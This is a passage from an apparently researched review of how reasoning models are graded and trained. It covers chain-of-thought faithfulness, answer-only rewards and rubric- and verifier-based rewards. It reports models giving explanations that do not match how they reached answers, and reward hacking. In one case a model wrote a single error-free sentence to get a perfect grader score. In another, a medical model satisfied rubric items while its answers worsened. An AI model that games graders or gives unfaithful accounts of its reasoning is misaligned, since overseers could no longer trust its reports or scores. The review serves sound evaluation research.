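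On MMLU questions, the first two methods could often predict the final answer from the beginning, long before it was apparent in the text. On GPQA Diamond, which is harder, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning progressed. The written working seems to matter more when a question takes several steps than when it mostly requires recall. This is encouraging for difficult derivations, but GPT-OSS-120B still showed a noticeable gap on GPQA Diamond.

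Newer models may rely less on written reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI's tests also suggest that Astra's reasoning is less faithful in some situations than an earlier model's. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in tests of its models, though less in the more powerful ones.

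Davies and Bearman recommend several kinds of test, because tests that use hints reveal only one way the text can mislead. Researchers can also alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or reword it without changing its meaning to see whether the model does worse. No leading developer publishes results from a full set of such tests.

An incomplete explanation can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the error rate falls from 20% to 14%, for a score of 30%.

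The 18 models the researchers tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 11% and 37%. But about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 explained that a car should drive straight on because it should avoid active intervention. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, GPT-5.2's answer changed to swerving. The questions concerned health, business and ethics, so these rates may not apply to scientific derivations.

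### Two questions about a derivation

A grader can ask whether the written argument supports the answer, or whether the model reached the answer that way. Barez and colleagues give an example where the first is true but the second is not. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers about that size. When asked how, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method does show that the answer is 95, but it did not accurately describe what the model had done.

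| | The model reached the answer this way | The model reached it another way |
|---|---|---|
| **The argument supports the answer** | Finding the block's speed from its energy | Explaining 36 + 59 by carrying the one |
| **The argument does not support the answer** | Using Planck's law without its "−1" terms | Inventing steps to end at the hinted 4 |

A benchmark of scientific work mainly needs to test whether the written argument is sound. Scientists judge a published result by its argument and evidence, which others can check, and a valid proof is no weaker because its author guessed the result first. A faithful account of how a model reached its answer can still fail to justify that answer. For example, the model that recalled the shape of the elastic rope admitted doing so, but the admission gave the reader no reason to believe the answer.

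The second question matters when people use a benchmark score to predict how a model will do on new problems. A model might remember an answer and then write a valid derivation, using the answer as a guide. The derivation would deserve full marks, but the model might fail on a problem whose answer it had never seen. Derivation-adjusted accuracy would not reveal this, because it excludes only the shortcuts that a judge can detect in the text.

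Benchmark makers can investigate this by combining Mayne and colleagues' approach with altered problems. Suppose a model uses the small-angle formula for a one-metre pendulum released at 40° and answers 2.006 seconds. If the derivation reflects how the model works, a reader should expect the model to answer 2.006 seconds at 60° as well. If it gives the correct answer, 2.153 seconds, then either it used a different method for the wider swing or the first derivation did not fully describe how it had worked. The reader could not have learned this from the first solution alone.

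## When the answer check becomes the training reward

Developers also use final-answer checks to train models by reinforcement learning. If a problem has a reference answer, the simplest reward is 1 for a matching answer and 0 for any other, regardless of the derivation. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it helped produce reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Training can therefore encourage the same faulty reasoning that final-answer benchmarks fail to detect.

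### Four solutions to one problem

Developers often use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem. Each solution gets a score relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the whole text of a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

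Suppose a model writes four solutions to the sliding-block problem, in which the block travels 5 m down a 30° slope and reaches 7 m/s.

| Solution | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy conservation, with no errors | 7 m/s | 1 | +1 |
| v² = g × distance, with no mention of the angle | 7 m/s | 1 | +1 |
| Energy conservation, with cos 30° instead of sin 30° | 9.2 m/s | 0 | −1 |
| Correct until the last step, which omits the ½ in ½mv² | 4.9 m/s | 0 | −1 |

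The correct formula is v² = 2g × distance × sin θ, where θ is the slope's angle. At 30°, 2 sin θ is 1, so the second solution's formula happens to work. On a 45° slope it would still give 7 m/s, but the correct speed is 8.3 m/s. Training strengthens this wrong formula exactly as much as the correct derivation. It also weakens the first two steps of the last solution, which are correct.

Training can reinforce a lucky solution even more strongly on a hard problem. If only the second of the four solutions had the right answer, its advantage would be 1.73.

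### How often flawed derivations earn the reward

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used Claude to check 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and reports flawed reasoning in 26.28% of those with correct answers. One problem asks for the fewest weighings that will identify a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. Qwen gave the correct answer, two, but its method began by weighing the 1 g and 2 g coins against the other two. Genuine coins would put 3 g on one side and 8 g on the other, so the heavier side reveals little about which coin is fake. A valid method could start by weighing the 2 g and 3 g coins against the 5 g coin.

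In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to problems from a training set. Of the 388 solutions with correct answers, 194 contained at least one wrong step. A reward based only on the final answer would have reinforced every step in these 388 solutions, including the 18.2% that were wrong. It would also have penalized every step in the solutions with wrong answers, although about half of those steps were correct. A language model judged the steps, so these figures are approximate.

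### Whether answer rewards still favour sound reasoning

Rewarding some bad derivations need not make a model's reasoning worse overall. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on answer checks should usually improve reasoning, because sound derivations reach the correct answer more often than unsound ones.

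Suppose 30% of a model's derivations for a problem are sound, and that sound derivations reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. Sound derivations then have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.41)/0.49, or about +1.0, and unsound ones (0.2 − 0.41)/0.49, or about −0.4. An unsound derivation that reaches the right answer still gets about +1.2, but four times as many unsound derivations reach a wrong answer and get about −0.8. On average, training makes sound reasoning more likely.

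The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the group is large enough for its average to be stable and contains both right and wrong answers. The second is that sound derivations reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the second can fail if a model has learned a wrong habit that happens to produce right answers.

The proof also treats all unsound derivations as one class. In the example, training strengthens any individual unsound method that succeeds more often than the average of 41%. That average rises as the model improves, so training should eventually weaken most such methods. But it will never weaken a method that always gives the right answer on the training problems. If every slope in the training set were at 30°, v² = g × distance would be one of these methods. So would unit errors that always cancel, or the small-angle formula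 if no pendulum in the training set swung far enough to make its answer wrong.

Wen and colleagues tested their claim on Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with answer rewards. Other researchers had found that a model without this training often catches up with a trained one when both get many attempts at each problem, which suggested that the training only helps a model find answers it could already reach. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, a US school competition with whole-number answers, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Its lead was less clear on two other mathematics tests. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, training did not help, perhaps because the training set contained only mathematics.

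An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. They also followed their own training run, in which the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the start. This supports their argument. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws. Those flaws also fit the evidence against their argument, including Uesato and colleagues' finding that a model trained only on answers had the most faulty steps, and Guo and colleagues' rejection of half the correct answers from two reasoning models.

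Models trained with answer rewards may also write reasoning that contributes little to their answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its reasoning short to see whether its answer depended on the rest, and gave the reasoning to another model to see whether it was enough to determine an answer. The first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. On a task that involved transforming a grid of numbers, for example, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well.

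These measures don't test whether the reasoning is correct, so the result doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) comes closer to contradicting them. It reports that, on problems combining text and images, answer rewards raised accuracy but not the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that such training changes what a model writes without reshaping how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

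The theory and the AIME results make it likely that answer rewards improve reasoning when bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. They give much less reason to expect models to get better at stating assumptions or checking applicability, since omitting these steps often doesn't lower the reward.

### Filtering the training samples

Ye and colleagues keep the answer reward but filter the solutions the model learns from. Their method, PROF (process consistency filter), scores the steps of each solution with a process reward model. It averages the step scores and penalizes solutions that have only one step or too many. It then ranks the solutions with correct answers separately from those with wrong answers.

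Suppose a model writes eight solutions, six with the right answer, and PROF keeps four. PROF keeps the numbers of right and wrong solutions as equal as it can, so it keeps both wrong ones and the two right ones with the best step scores. If there are too many wrong solutions, one version of PROF drops some at random, and the other drops those with the highest step scores. The model then trains on the remaining solutions with the ordinary reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right.

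The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. For comparison, Ye and colleagues also tried adding the step scores directly to the reward.

| Model | Answer reward only | Step scores added to the reward | PROF, wrong solutions dropped at random | PROF, both groups ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
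| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

PROF's gains are small, and on LLaMA one version did worse than the answer reward alone. The filter is also fairly weak. When it dropped the lower-scoring half of the solutions with correct answers, it removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, but dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. By these figures, the share of flawed solutions among those it kept would fall from 26% to about 18%.

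Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct test answers from the model trained with answer rewards alone and 6% of those from the model trained with PROF. Ye and colleagues don't say in their main account how many answers they checked, so the two-point difference may not mean much. Both rates are far below the untrained model's 26.28%. The samples differ, but the drop somewhat supports Wen and colleagues' view that answer rewards already discourage a good deal of bad reasoning.

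### Rewarding a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer reward. They were particularly concerned about "miracle steps", in which a solution produces the right expression without deriving it. They suspect that the model often remembers the answer. When they made Qwen3-4B answer without any working, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems where it had written miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems where its solutions had other flaws.

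Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem. Under these rubrics, a solution should connect its steps, check that operations are allowed, and cover every case. The rubrics are meant to accept any valid method. A small model trained for the purpose then used the rubric to score each solution from 0 to 10, and this score was the reward. The table compares the flaws in solutions that reached correct answers after training with each reward.

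| Flaw | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Operations used without checking that they are allowed | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors with no effect on the answer | 67 | 118 |

Harmless errors probably became more common because the model wrote longer derivations, which left more room for slips. Unchecked operations, the closest of these flaws to a missing applicability check, fell by half, while assumptions improved less.

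The rubric reward also helped the model solve problems. On AIME 2024, the share of problems it answered correctly with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged these results, so it could have favoured the model trained on its rubrics, but human checks found no such preference.

A single rubric score still rewards the good and bad steps in a solution alike. Xie and colleagues therefore had a judge assign each rubric item to a step, and rewarded the steps separately. This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 69.0% to 72.5%. On AIME 2025, all 14 of its correct answers had entirely correct steps, compared with 10 of 12 when the rubric gave one score for the whole solution. These counts are too small to show a reliable difference in reasoning.

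### Training a model to check its own proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, give two reasons for rewarding more than the final answer. A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. They trained one model to judge proofs, then used its verdicts to train another model to write proofs.

Experts first gave each proof in a sample a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had fatal flaws. The verifier listed a proof's faults and scored it, and its reward was higher the closer its score was to the expert's. But it could get full reward for scoring a bad proof correctly while listing faults that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and made its assessment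 part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The proof writer has to assess its own work as well. Apart from a requirement about format, its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

A model that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it accurately explains what is wrong with the proof, and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. Only a complete proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

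DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large search in which a proof had to pass 64 separate checks to be accepted as finished. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. Mathematical experts assessed the proofs, so these results don't depend on the system's own verifier.

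Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, built on this approach with three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. They trained one version with much the same reward but without the self-assessment. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Two of the versions each judged every proof eight times, and the search accepted a proof only if it received full marks all 16 times. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) similarly trains a verifier with a reward for well-founded criticism and requires all eight verdicts on a proof to be favourable.

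Moshkov and colleagues compared their strict rule with the verdicts of three outside models on 300 proofs, many of them deliberately difficult. The rule accepted only 1.1% of the proofs the models marked incorrect, but rejected 81.3% of those they marked correct. Rejecting a good proof only delays a search, but a benchmark that graded derivations this way would deny credit to most of the sound ones.

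Adding judges doesn't help when they all miss the same fault. At the olympiad, the official graders gave the system's proofs for problems 3 and 6 one point each, but both its own verifiers and the outside models gave them too much credit. In the 300-proof test, all three Nemotron versions gave one accepted proof full marks on every reading, yet a counterexample showed that its conclusion was false.

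### Learning to satisfy the grader

A model trained against a grader can also exploit the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on AIME problems, with a grader's step scores as the only reward. With one grader, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the model never answered more than about 4% of the problems correctly. Rewording its solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in score on a later set of problems, which means that much of what the model had learned was a style that the grader scored highly.

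The other grader looked for the first wrong step. The model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because this sentence contains no mathematical error, it earned a perfect score, while the model's accuracy fell to zero.

Other researchers have seen similar behaviour. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes models that earned high scores with empty or nonsensical responses, or with only one step. In *ScalePRM* (2025), some models padded their solutions with extra steps and others put everything into a single step, depending on how the reward combined the step scores.

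Keeping the answer check in the reward doesn't always prevent this. When Ye and colleagues added step scores to the answer reward, responses grew longer and more repetitive, and accuracy fell below the level reached with the answer reward alone. PROF avoided this, probably because it uses step scores only to choose among solutions and never rewards the model directly for a higher score.

Rubrics are open to the same problem. In Xie and colleagues' tests, training on a whole-solution rubric raised the average number of self-correction phrases per answer from 0.9 to 25.4. It also left 48.1% of answers looping, though the untrained model looped even more often, so the rubric didn't cause the looping. When each step was rewarded separately instead, answers averaged 14.8 self-correction phrases and 26.5% of them looped.

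The clearest cases come from medicine, where rubrics list what a good answer should contain. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which covers clinical consultations, training raised the coverage of rubric items by five points, but the appropriateness of the answers fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. Su and colleagues' SciIF training also rewarded a model for including listed items, but the model's share of correct answers ended no lower than it began.

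A more accurate grader can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a medical model trained with a strong judge. Three leading models compared its answers with those of the untrained version. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. A benchmark that used the same rubric as the training would have recorded this decline as an improvement.
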